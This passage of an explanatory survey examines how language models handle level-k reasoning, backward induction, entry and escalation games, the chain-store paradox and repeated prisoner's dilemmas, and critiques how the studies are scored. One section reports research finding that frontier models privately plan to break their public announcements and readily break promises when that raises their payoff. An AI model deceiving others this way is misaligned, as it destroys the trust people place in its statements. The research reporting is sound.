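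Many of the wrong moves were habitual. In Fibonacci Nim, the researchers sampled 20 answers to the same position and often found that one move dominated, right or wrong. They then had copies of a model debate the move for three rounds. Moves that began with more than half of the answers became more common, even when they were wrong. A simple formula fitted the results closely. If *p*₀ is a move's initial share and *p* its current share, the next round's share is *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*p*₀. The first term covers pairs of copies that already agree on the move, and the second covers disagreements, which the move wins with probability *p*₀. A move that starts at 60% rises to about 65% after one round and 74% after three, whether or not it is correct. A model that gives the same answer every time, or persuades copies of itself, has therefore not shown that it worked the position out.

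### The 11–20 game

In the 11–20 money request game, each number of reasoning steps leads to a different answer, so the game is better for locating a model's error than win-or-lose games, which don't always show where the model went wrong. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) describes the original rules, in which two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 at the same time and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

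In level-*k* reasoning, a naive level 0 player asks for 20. Level 1 makes the best reply, 19, which earns 39 with the bonus. Level 2 makes the best reply to 19, which is 18, and so on down to level 9, which asks for 11. Nobody can undercut 11, so the best reply to it is 20 and the cycle starts again.

In the 11–20 game, both players choose at once, so there is no game tree to solve, and results from level-*k* games like this one are only indirect evidence about sequential play. Level-*k* reasoning and backward induction both involve finding one player's best choice, taking it as given, and then finding the other player's best choice. The game tree determines how many times to repeat this in backward induction, but in a level-*k* game the player has to be told how many steps the opponent takes, or guess.

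### Wrong steps and wrong lengths

A chain of best replies can fail because one of the replies is wrong, or because the chain is too short or too long even though every reply is right. In August 2026, Zhang and Sarkar's *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* measured these two failures separately in Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

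One version of the 11–20 game uses different numbers to make memorised answers useless. Players request an amount from 50 to 70 and receive it, plus a bonus of 24 for asking exactly 2 less than the other player or 8 for asking exactly 1 less. A level-0 player asks for 70. The best reply is to ask for 68, which earns 92, compared with 77 for asking for 69 and 70 for asking for 70. Each further level of reasoning lowers the request by another 2.

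A model told that its opponent is at level 5 should write the chain 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 60, conclude that the opponent will ask for 60, and answer 58. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extracted the chain from each written answer without seeing the final choice. A program then calculated what share of the links were exact best replies and checked whether the chain had the right length.

Sonnet 4.6 reasoned correctly at each step but often took the wrong number of steps. When the correct answer was beyond level 4, it typically stopped one level short. Against the level-5 opponent, this means it expects 62 and answers 60. That is the right reply to 62, but the opponent doesn't choose 62, so Sonnet earns 60 instead of 82. Across four games, Sonnet chose exactly the right number in 41% to 54% of trials and was within one level in 91% to 100%. The other three models were exactly right in 71% to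 93%.

A model could answer most of these questions without working through the steps, by subtracting 2 for each level. One of the four games guards against this. Five players sit in a ring and request numbers from 1 to 20, with a bonus of 10 for requesting exactly 3 less than the left-hand neighbour and a bonus of 3 for requesting exactly 7 more than the right-hand one. The correct sequence is 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. A model that kept subtracting 3 would be right at only three of the nine levels that counted. DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemma scored 87%, 86% and 71%, so they must usually have done more than continue a pattern.

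Sonnet's steps were sound, but its answers were off by a constant amount from a particular level onward. This looks very different from the compounding errors people often predict for long chains. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, it completes *n* steps without error with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.95, this is 86% for three steps and 60% for ten. With *p* = 0.99, it is 90% for ten. Compounding produces a gradual decline as chains get longer, and a wrong step somewhere in the working.

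The prompt's wording also changed at that level. It described the thinking of opponents at levels 0 to 3 in ordinary language ("a basic strategic thinker", for instance), but gave only the number from level 4 upward. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of depth. A model that took "Level 5" as an instruction to play at level 5 itself would also answer 60, so the error may come from misreading the prompt rather than from a limit on lookahead. Sonnet also ran at its provider's default reasoning setting, while the researchers explicitly requested reasoning from Qwen and Gemma. The result is good evidence about the kind of error Sonnet made in this test, but weak evidence about how far it can look ahead.

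In a game tree, the payoffs at the ends show where the chain begins, which should make errors in the number of steps rarer. They can still happen if a model skips a node or loses track of whose turn it is, and an error of one step can reverse the answer. In one-pile Nim, it makes 5 stones look like a winning position. Errors may also compound more in trees, because the number of calculations can grow much faster than the lookahead depth. A tree with two actions at every node and ten successive decisions has 1,023 decision nodes. Many mistakes would not affect the opening move, so *pⁿ* with *n* = 1,023 would greatly underestimate the chance of getting that move right, but writing out the whole solution is still clearly a poor plan.

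Zhang and Sarkar also hid the opponent's level and showed the models 30 of its past moves instead. Even with the least noisy histories, accuracy was 81% to 91% in the altered 11–20 game but below 3% in a bargaining game. The way answers were marked probably explains much of the low bargaining accuracy. In that game, two players demand parts of 20. If the demands total more than 20, the player who demanded less gets 80% of that demand and the other gets nothing. Under the researchers' sampling formula, an opponent whose most common demand was 15 also demanded 14 about a quarter of the time and 13 about an eighth of the time. The answer marked correct was 14, the best reply to 15. But a demand of 14 earns nothing against 13 or 14. The demand with the highest expected payoff is 12, so a model that took the noise into account would have scored zero.

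### Reasoning-trained and ordinary models

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Lee and Kader, December 2024) is an early comparison of reasoning-trained and ordinary models. It tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which was reasoning-trained, alongside five ordinary models. One of the games was the beauty contest, in which 11 players each choose a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If naive players average 50, a level-1 player chooses about 33 and a level-2 player about 22.

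Lee and Kader estimated the average number of reasoning steps from 100 answers per model: 4.4 for o1-preview, 2.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.4 for GPT-4, 0.9 for Claude 2.1, and 0 for GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant. Human players typically average around 1.5. When told the other players' numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 could work out the right reply. Most of the ordinary models could therefore take a single step, and differed mainly in how many steps they took in a row.

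Even o1's score depended partly on familiarity. When the target was four-thirds of the average, so that the reasoning led upward instead of downward, o1's estimate fell to 0.8 and every other model's fell to 0. Lee and Kader suggest that the published literature, and so the training data, mostly covers the downward version.

*LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) made a broader comparison of 22 models. Three reasoning-trained models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had the greatest estimated depth of reasoning overall. But longer chains of reasoning did not consistently produce better decisions, so the length of a model's working is a poor measure of its quality.

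Nearly all of those games were simultaneous. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), includes results for one sequential game. The model chooses a row, and a second player sees the choice and picks a column. The model's payoff comes first:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 0** | (0, 5) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
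| **Row 1** | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | (−1, −1) |
| **Row 2** | (2, 4) | (4, 3) | (0, −2) |

The second player would answer row 0 with column 0, row 1 with column 1 and row 2 with column 0. These replies give the model payoffs of 0, 3 and 2, so it should choose row 1. Over 30 runs each, o1 had an estimated depth of 2.8, while o3-mini scored 0.6, DeepSeek-R1 0.5 and GPT-4o 0.2. Two of the three overall leaders did poorly in the only game that required backward induction.

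These scores are hard to interpret, however. Row 1 also contains the largest payoff, 5, and has the highest average, so a model could choose it without considering the second player. A model that avoided row 1 may have been wary of the −1. That fear is misplaced, because the second player could inflict the −1 only by accepting −1 instead of 3, much like the incumbent who threatens a price war. But the prompt for this game, unlike most of the others, did not tell the model to maximise the payoff, so caution was not clearly a mistake.

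The prompt also told models to give only their choice and "not include any thinking process". This handicaps ordinary models most, because reasoning-trained models still work through the problem before they answer. When Jia and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning instead, GPT-4o's estimate in this game rose from 0.2 to 1.6, but the estimate for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning-trained model, fell from 1.7 to 0.2.

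### When models stop iterating

A model may stop after a few steps of reasoning even when it can do more. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli told eight models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, how deeply their opponent reasoned and asked for the best reply. The reasoning-trained models found it reliably at much greater depths than the ordinary ones. Their mistakes in the beauty contest were often slips in decimal arithmetic, and accepting answers within 10% of the correct number, instead of 5%, often improved the scores noticeably.

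In the beauty contest, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking most often stopped at level 3 when they could choose their own depth, although they could go deeper on request. Stopping there can be sensible, because level 3 is the best reply to an opponent who stops at level 2, and level 10 is a bad one. A test that scores only depth would still rate level 10 higher.

As the games became more complex, the models sometimes replaced explicit recursion with rules of thumb. These rules were stable, differed from model to model, and did not match known human biases. A model that solves a sequential game with a small tree may therefore fail on one with a large tree, even if each step is still easy, because it may stop working through the steps.

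Written reasoning is only partial evidence of what a model computes, so *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models* (Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea, September 2026) examines internal activations. It studies four open-weight models (Llama 3.1, GPT-OSS and two versions of Qwen2.5) playing 144 simultaneous games with two actions per player. Simple classifiers trained on the activations could identify which action a model's own payoffs favoured against an opponent choosing at random, but they did no better than chance at identifying which action the opponent's payoffs favoured.

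This matters because backward induction depends on the opponent's incentives. Three of the four models also behaved as if they were near level 1, as human players did, meaning they responded to an opponent who does not think strategically. The choices of GPT-OSS, the only reasoning-trained model, fit a depth of about 2. Ferraz and colleagues warn that this depth describes its choices and does not prove that it reasons more deeply internally. They recorded GPT-OSS only after it had finished reasoning, so they could have missed the moment when it considered the other player. A simple classifier can also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

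## Entry and escalation games: telling an empty threat from a credible one

A player that considers only its own payoffs can do well in an entry game, because entering happens to be the right move, but the same habit hurts it when the other side really would retaliate. *Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua et al., 2024) tested language models on both kinds of game.

A November 2024 study ran five sequential games, ten times each, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and o1. Only o1 was trained for reasoning. The games were the Escalation Game, TriGame, Hot-cold, Draco and an entry game in which the threat to fight is empty. Developers have since replaced this generation of models.

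### When retaliation is credible

In the Escalation Game, a player who retaliates ends up with −1 and a player who gives way ends up with −2, so the threat to retaliate is credible. The tree below is built around that comparison, and its other payoffs are only illustrative. Two states are in a dispute, and State A's payoff comes first:

```
State A
 ├── hold back ───────────────────► (0, 0)
 └── threaten ──► State B
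                   ├── concede ───► (1, −2)
                   └── escalate ──► State A
                                     ├── back down ──► (−2, 1)
                                     └── fight ──────► (−1, −1)
```

At the last node, A would fight, because −1 is better than −2. B gets −2 by conceding and −1 by escalating, so it escalates. A therefore gets −1 if it threatens and 0 if it holds back, so it should hold back.

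A's own threat to fight is also credible, but B escalates anyway because B loses less in a war than by conceding. To deter someone, a threat has to be believable, and carrying it out has to leave the target worse off than giving way. If B lost only 0.5 by conceding, B would concede, and A should threaten and collect 1. A's best opening move therefore depends on how much B loses by conceding, a number that appears only in B's payoffs.

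### The scores

These are the shares of the ten runs in which play reached equilibrium:

| Model | Entry game | Escalation Game | TriGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| o1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Ten runs can reliably show only large differences. A model that succeeds ten times out of ten could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 69%, and one that never succeeds could have a rate as high as 31%. The difference between 0.0 and 0.2 in the Escalation Game is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. The gap between o1 and the other three models is stronger evidence. If o1 and Opus were equally good at the Escalation Game, a split of ten successes to two would come up less than once in a thousand tries.

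The first two columns are more informative together than apart. A model might press ahead with probability *q* whenever it can, whether or not the other side would retaliate. If incumbents always accommodate, this model succeeds in a share *q* of entry games. It succeeds in a share 1 − *q* of escalation games, where the right choice is to hold back. Its two scores add up to 1 whatever the value of *q*, so only a total well above 1 is evidence that a model can tell an empty threat from a credible one.

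Sonnet's total is 1.0, which is what a model that always pressed ahead would get. Opus scored 1.2, which could be luck with so few runs. GPT-4o scored 0.6, so it must have made some further mistake, such as fighting after entry when it played the incumbent. The total for o1 is 2.0, the maximum.

### Chasing the largest payoff, or looking too short a way ahead

TriGame offers the first mover a payoff of 20 that correct play does not lead to. A smaller tree is enough to show how such a lure works:

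```
First player
 ├── left ────────────────► (6, 6)
 └── right ──► Second player
                ├── up ───► (20, 2)
                └── down ─► (3, 8)
```

If the first player goes right, the second player would choose down to get 8 instead of 2. That leaves the first player with 3, so the correct move is left, which gets it 6. A player that heads towards its own largest payoff will go right.

This habit would account for most of the table. In the entry game, the entrant's largest payoff comes after entering, and the incumbent's best reply is to accommodate, so two payoff-chasers reach the solution every time. In the escalation tree above, A's largest payoff is the 1 it would get if B conceded, so a payoff-chaser threatens. Sonnet's scores of 1.0, 0.0 and 0.0 fit this pattern exactly, and Opus's nearly do. GPT-4o's don't, because a payoff-chaser would not miss an entry game's solution six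 times out of ten.

The models may have looked one reply ahead but not two, which is enough for an entry game, where there is only one reply to consider, but perhaps not for a deeper tree. Hua and colleagues found that models departed from rational play more often as sequential trees got deeper. But short lookahead is a less convincing explanation of a bad threat in the escalation tree. Conceding gives B −2, and no outcome in the tree is worse for B, so a player that checked B's payoffs even one move ahead would have reason to doubt that B would concede. A model that threatens anyway has probably paid little attention to B's payoffs.

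Results from these games can't settle the question, because the deeper games also contain the tempting payoffs. It would take a pair of trees that pull the two explanations apart. The tree with the 20 is one half of such a pair, since one reply of lookahead solves it and payoff-chasing fails. The other half could look like this:

```
First player
 ├── stop ──────────────────────► (3, 3)
 └── go on ──► Second player
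                ├── stop ───────► (1, 4)
                └── go on ──► First player
                               ├── up ────► (5, 6)
                               └── down ──► (0, 0)
```

The first player would choose up at the last node, so the second player goes on to get 6 instead of 4. The first player should therefore go on at the start. A payoff-chaser also makes this choice, because it wants the 5. Now suppose the first player looks no further than the last node and values it at the average of its two outcomes, (2.5, 3). It then expects the second player to stop and take 4 rather than 3. That would leave the first player with 1, so it wrongly stops at the start and takes 3.

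The two explanations that involve no faulty reasoning could apply here too. A model that plays only to finish ahead of its rival has little reason to hold back in the escalation tree, because holding back and fighting both leave the two sides level. A model may also expect its opponent to concede by mistake. If B concedes with probability *p*, and otherwise there is a war, a threat earns A *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average. When *p* is above one half, this is more than 0 and threatening is the better move. The ordinary models did so badly that it would have been reasonable to expect such mistakes from another of them.

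A dislike of conflict can't explain a reckless threat, because it would have led A to hold back, which is the game's solution.

### Ten correct entries and an empty threat

Opus and Sonnet reached equilibrium in all ten entry games, but this is weak evidence that either recognised an empty threat. A model that simply favoured bold moves would get the same result, and their scores in the Escalation Game suggest that this may be what happened.

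A model could also answer the entry game correctly from memory, without comparing any payoffs, if it has read "enter, accommodate" in many textbooks. The game is the one-period version of Reinhard Selten's 1978 chain-store game, which economists still use as a starting point, as in *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (2026).

The scoring adds a further problem. Hua and colleagues scored play against Nash equilibrium, which does not rule out the empty threat. An entry game can end in three ways:

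| What happens | Nash equilibrium | Subgame perfect |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates | Yes | Yes |
| The entrant stays out | Yes, if the incumbent planned to fight | No |
| The entrant enters and the incumbent fights | No | No |

An observer can't check the condition in the second row from the moves alone, because an incumbent that never faces entry never shows how it would respond. The scoring also makes GPT-4o's 0.4 hard to interpret. If only the first outcome counted as a success, its failures could include games in which the entrant was too cautious to enter. If staying out also counted, all six failures were price wars that hurt the incumbent and gained it nothing.

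Recording the three outcomes separately would solve this with no extra work. The experimenter could also ask every incumbent for its plan before the entrant moves, which would include games where nobody enters.

### Prompting a model to do the induction

Hua and colleagues then gave the models a "workflow", a set of prompts that guides their reasoning. For sequential games, the prompts take the model through backward induction, from the last decisions to the first, and the model makes every comparison itself without using a solver.

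The procedure generally helped, but Opus still produced a faulty strategy in the Escalation Game. The escalation tree above shows how a single mistake can cause this, and that its effect depends on where in the tree it occurs.

The model can find the right opening move even if it misjudges the last one. Suppose it wrongly decides that A would back down at the last node. B would then get 1 by escalating and −2 by conceding, so B still escalates. A would get −2 by threatening, so A still holds back.

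A mistake at B's node is much worse. If the model ranks −2 above −1, an easy slip with negative numbers, it concludes that B would concede and that A should threaten. It reaches the same wrong answer if it compares A's payoffs at that node instead of B's, because A prefers 1 to −1. In this second case, the model follows the steps of backward induction but is still payoff-chasing, because it picks the outcome A would like at every node.

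An experimenter can catch these errors by having the model state who moves at each node, which two numbers that player compares, and which is larger. A final answer of "threaten" does not show which step went wrong, and a model can answer "hold back" even after making a mistake.

A good score with the workflow is also evidence of a narrower skill than a good score without it, because the researchers have told the model which method to use. o1 got its perfect scores in the table without this help.

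### Talk and contracts before play

Hua and colleagues also ran games in which the models could negotiate before they moved. Talk alone does not change the solution of these game trees, but it lets one player try to persuade another.

In the tree with the 20, the second player has a good reason to promise "up". If the first player believes the promise and goes right, the second player can break it by choosing down and get 8 instead of the 6 it would otherwise get. But it would never sign a binding contract to choose up, because keeping the promise would leave it with 2. A negotiator can therefore test a promise by asking whether the other side would agree to be bound by it.

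Newer models do make promises of this kind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games over ten rounds, and recorded each model's private plan, public announcement and final action. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually written the departure into its private plan before making the announcement. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of departures were planned in this way. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) likewise found that frontier models readily break public promises in one-shot games when doing so raises their payoff.

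However, Shi and colleagues found that the same model could keep its word perfectly in one game and almost never in another. Some models also treated announcements as binding commitments, while others treated them as cheap talk, meaning statements that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. When the two kinds played each other, a gap in payoffs opened in the first round and lasted for all ten. Treating announcements as commitments is a serious weakness in a model facing a threat, because every announced threat would look credible to it.

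*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested messages, binding contracts and other interventions on newer models and improved outcomes by up to 18%. Results also depended heavily on the partner. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.88 when paired with itself but averaged 0.67 with other models, mostly because a cooperative player does badly in the prisoner's dilemma when its partner defects. The 18% gain is in joint outcomes, and improving those is a different goal from finding the equilibrium. A contract that makes a threat credible could help the threatener and leave the target worse off.

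### Changing the payoffs

Frontier models were very accurate at naming the type of game in *GT-HarmBench*, so they could often recall the usual solution without working it out. A good way to test whether a model is reasoning or recalling is to change the game's payoffs so that the usual solution is wrong.

Hua and colleagues altered payoffs in only two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and only with Claude 3 Opus. Neither game is sequential in its standard form. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) altered both the payoffs and the names of the actions in the prisoner's dilemma and rock–paper–scissors. Those changes test whether a model detects that a familiar game is different, but not whether it detects that a threat has become credible.

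An experimenter could easily alter the escalation tree in this way by raising B's payoff for conceding from −2 to −0.5. A model that judges the threat should then switch from holding back to threatening, while a model that recites the standard answer would still hold back.

### The nearest tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of Hua and colleagues' five game trees on models from 2025 or 2026, or a test that pairs an empty threat with a credible one. Current reasoning-trained models can probably solve trees of that size, since o1 scored 1.0 in the three games tabulated above. This is a fairly safe guess, though it is based on one old model.

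*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest recent survey, covering 25 models and 38 games, but it includes no sequential entry or escalation game. The closest is chicken, in which two players choose at the same time whether to give way or go straight. Each wants the other to give way, but if neither does, both get their worst payoff.

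Affonso measured how often models took the risky option across two versions of chicken and two games about sending messages. For 20 of the 25 models, this risk-taking index was below 0.09. These models look far more cautious than the ordinary models of 2024 in the Escalation Game, although the games are too different for a direct comparison. Constant caution can also be poor judgement, because the best reply to an opponent that always gives way in chicken is to go straight ahead. A model that gives way to everyone makes the opposite mistake from one that threatens everyone. Affonso included four fixed opponents for chicken, and it would be informative to know whether each model adjusted to them, but the most capable models played only once in each condition, which is too little to tell.

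Players who cannot see each other's payoffs face a different problem, because they have to judge whether the other side is bluffing. One of the games in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* isolates this problem. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides how high the other player's claim has to be before they challenge it. A challenger gains 4 points for exposing a bluff and loses 2 for a false accusation. If the chance of a bluff is *p*, a challenge earns 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average, so the challenger gains points on average when *p* is above one third.

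In the equilibrium given for this game, one third of the challengeable claims are bluffs. A player with a 5 claims 5, while a player with a 1 claims 5 half the time and 6 the other half. Honest 5s are therefore twice as common as false ones, and the opponent gains nothing on average by challenging. If players bluffed more often, the opponent would gain on average by challenging, and if they bluffed less often, the opponent would lose.

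The seven models tested did not bluff in this calibrated way. Their bluff rates ranged from 11% to 73%, and a model's average rate predicted its later choices at least as well as any of the equilibrium theories tested. For some models, the rate depended heavily on the prompt's wording. A new framing raised GPT-4o-mini's rate from 8% to about 66%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. An opponent that had learned to trust GPT-4o-mini under the first wording would have been badly misled under the second. The strength of a model's claim as evidence therefore depends on the model, and sometimes on the prompt.

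Real disputes have no stated payoffs and no fixed list of possible claims. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, simulated the dispute over Greenland by having eight frontier models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented an American acquisition as a real possibility. In the English-language games, escalation fell back to near its usual level when prompts stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of the games that passed the researchers' checks, and only three of the models ever achieved this.

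Adl and Williams estimated from each model's choices how much weight it gave to material gain, returning favours and injuries, equality, norms and consistency with its commitments. Because they did not check those choices against known payoffs, mistakes are hard to identify. A model that escalates because it has misjudged its opponent can look like one that values power highly. The effect of the prompts is ambiguous for the same reason, since a government that has just learned that coercion is a real possibility may be right to respond more forcefully.

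Adl and Williams's account of Greenland's position also shows how hard it is to judge a real threat. A 2009 law allows the people of Greenland to choose independence. But they would lose an annual Danish grant of about 3.4 billion kroner, roughly 60% of Greenland's public revenue, and Adl and Williams conclude that this makes independence hard to present as an immediate prospect. To judge whether Greenland would really leave, a model would have to estimate how much its people value independence and how they might replace the money, then compare the gain with the loss. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) gives models a still harder task by placing them in nuclear crises where each side has to judge the other's threats from what it has said and done so far.

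## Repeated games with a known last round

In a single entry game, the incumbent accommodates because a price war costs it money and gains it nothing. If it faces a series of entrants and everyone knows which is the last, backward induction implies that it should never fight, even though fighting the first entrant seems like a way to scare off the rest. The same argument rules out cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, and most tests of language models on this kind of reasoning use that game.

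### The chain-store paradox

Reinhard Selten published the puzzle in 1978. Suppose a chain store has branches in 20 towns. One town at a time, a different local firm decides whether to open a competing shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. The payoffs in each town are those of the entry game, so the chain gets 2 if the firm stays out, 1 if the firm enters and the chain accommodates it, and −1 if the firm enters and the chain fights.

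In town 20, the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it would accommodate, and the firm enters. In town 19, the chain knows that the last firm will enter whatever happens, so a fight would cost it 2 and change nothing later. It accommodates there as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to town 1. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, all 20 firms enter, the chain never fights, and it earns 20.

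A chain that ignored this argument might do much better. If it fought the first three firms and the other 17 then stayed away, it would earn −3 + 34 = 31. Even after six fights it would still do better, earning 22. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* recounts that Selten found the equilibrium implausible because he expected firms that had seen several fights to change their behaviour.

The backward induction is valid, but it requires a firm in town 4 that has just seen three fights to remain certain that the chain will accommodate, even though the theory predicted none of those fights. A sensible firm would start to suspect that it had misjudged the chain's payoffs.

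### How slight doubt restores deterrence

In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, added this suspicion to the game. They assumed a small probability that the incumbent is "tough" and always fights, and that only the incumbent knows whether it is. A normal incumbent then has a reason to fight early, because accommodating even once would reveal that it is normal.

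Two towns are enough to show how this works if price wars do less damage to the chain. Suppose a fight gives a normal chain 0.5 instead of −1. Its threat to fight would still be empty in a single game, because accommodating gives it 1. But fighting now lowers its payoff by only 0.5, and scaring off one later firm raises it by 1. Let *q* be the probability that the chain is tough, with *q* below 2/3.

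1. In town 2, a normal chain accommodates. The firm there stays out if it puts the chance of toughness above 2/3, the same threshold as in the single entry game.
2. In town 1, a normal chain can't be certain to accommodate. A fight would then prove toughness and keep the second firm out, so the chain would prefer to fight.
3. It can't be certain to fight either. A fight would then prove nothing, and the second firm would enter anyway.
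4. A normal chain therefore fights with a probability *f* that leaves the second firm exactly undecided after a fight. This requires *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*) = 2/3, so *f* = *q* / (2(1 − *q*)). The second firm then stays out half the time, which makes the expected gain from fighting equal to its cost.
5. The first firm expects a fight with probability *q* + (1 − *q*)*f* = 1.5*q*. It stays out if this is above 2/3, which means *q* above 4/9.

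With one town, deterrence requires a 2/3 chance that the chain is tough. With two towns, 4/9 is enough, which is (2/3)². With *n* towns left, the requirement is (2/3)*ⁿ*, so with ten towns a chance of about 1.7% keeps the first firm out. A normal chain rarely has to fight in the early towns, because the firms there don't test it. The same logic applies under the original payoffs, but a fight there lowers the chain's payoff by 2 and has to deter more than two firms to be worthwhile, so deterrence needs a longer series.

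*Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* studies a game in which entrants also receive news about the incumbent's type after every round. The news gradually wears away a normal incumbent's false reputation. Deterrence can still work in long games if the cost of fighting is low enough, but above a certain cost it fails, however patient the incumbent is. This could be a problem for a company that negotiates through a publicly available language model, because its rivals can run the same model and see how it responds to entry.

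The 1982 results also make the chain-store game harder to score. A model that fights the first entrant may have failed to reason backward, or it may have correctly judged that the entrants aren't sure what kind of incumbent they face.

### Language models as incumbents

No published study appears to have tested language models on Selten's game. The closest work is a thesis by Parekh (2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 made the decisions in a market where an incumbent faces repeated threats of entry. The model learned predation, accepting losses to drive a rival away, when theory allowed both predation and accommodation. It also adopted aggressive strategies when theory allowed only accommodation, so it was not just reproducing the textbook answer to the one-period game. But it learned its strategy during play, so the result is weak evidence about whether it can work out the end of a game in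 advance.

A direct test would need two versions of the same prompt. In the first, all the players know that the incumbent maximises its own payoff and that everyone else knows this too. In the second, there is a 5% chance that the incumbent always fights. With 20 towns and the cheaper price war, a model playing a normal incumbent should accommodate the first entrant in the first version and fight it in the second.

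### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A common version has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| **Defect** | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). If the players meet repeatedly, though, each can reward cooperation and punish defection. With ten rounds and a known end, the incentive to cooperate disappears by the same backward reasoning as in the chain-store game. Both players defect in round ten. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they defect in round nine too, and so on back to the start. The subgame perfect equilibrium is to defect in all ten rounds.

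Affonso included this game in his 25-model survey of April 2026. The prompt described the payoffs in words and gave the full history of play, the current round and the total number of rounds. Neutral letters replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect", and the letters changed from one trial to the next.

Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials of each combination. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial each. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 fixed strategies, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

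The table shows how often selected models cooperated:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
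| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of repeated games with a known end. The newer Claude models cooperate much more often than that, and the Gemini models less often.

Affonso sorts the models into three types. He suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake. He thinks Gemini 3 Pro has learned how finitely repeated games work, and that it builds trust and then exploits it when nobody can retaliate. GPT-5 Nano defects regardless of what its opponent does.

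Each combination was run only once, but the rates correspond to 72 games in total for Opus 4.6 and 61 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini cooperated in 33 games in round nine and none in round ten, while Opus cooperated in 40 and then 41. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, but it is much less clear what it has to do with backward induction.

### Defecting at the end takes only one comparison

With a lookahead depth of one, a player can decide to defect in round ten by noticing that no round follows and that defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Backward induction starts to matter only in round nine, when the player has to use its conclusion about round ten to decide what to do. A model that cooperates in round nine and defects in round ten has therefore solved the last round but shown no sign of reasoning backward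 from it.

GPT-4.1's results support this. The model was not trained to produce long chains of reasoning, yet it stopped cooperating in the last round almost as completely as Gemini 3 Pro did.

Stopping after one step can also be the best thing to do. These are the total scores of four plans against tit-for-tat over ten rounds:

| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Cooperate throughout | 30 |
| Defect only in round 10 | 32 |
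| Defect in rounds 9 and 10 | 30 |
| Defect throughout | 14 |

The best reply to tit-for-tat is to defect only in round ten. Full backward induction recommends defecting in every round, which would earn less than half as much. It assumes an opponent who anticipates the end of the game, but tit-for-tat copies the other player's previous move regardless of how many rounds remain.

In level-*k* reasoning, if a level-0 player uses tit-for-tat, a level-1 player defects only in round ten. A level-2 player expects this and defects from round nine, a level-3 player from round eight, and a level-10 player reaches the equilibrium by defecting from the start. Gemini 3 Pro's sharp drop looks like level 1, but nothing in the experiment required deeper reasoning. None of the fixed strategies Affonso describes depends on how many rounds remain, so Gemini never faced an opponent that defected early because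 the end was near. A fairer test of depth would pair Gemini 3 Pro with a copy of itself and check whether its first defection moved to earlier rounds over repeated matches.

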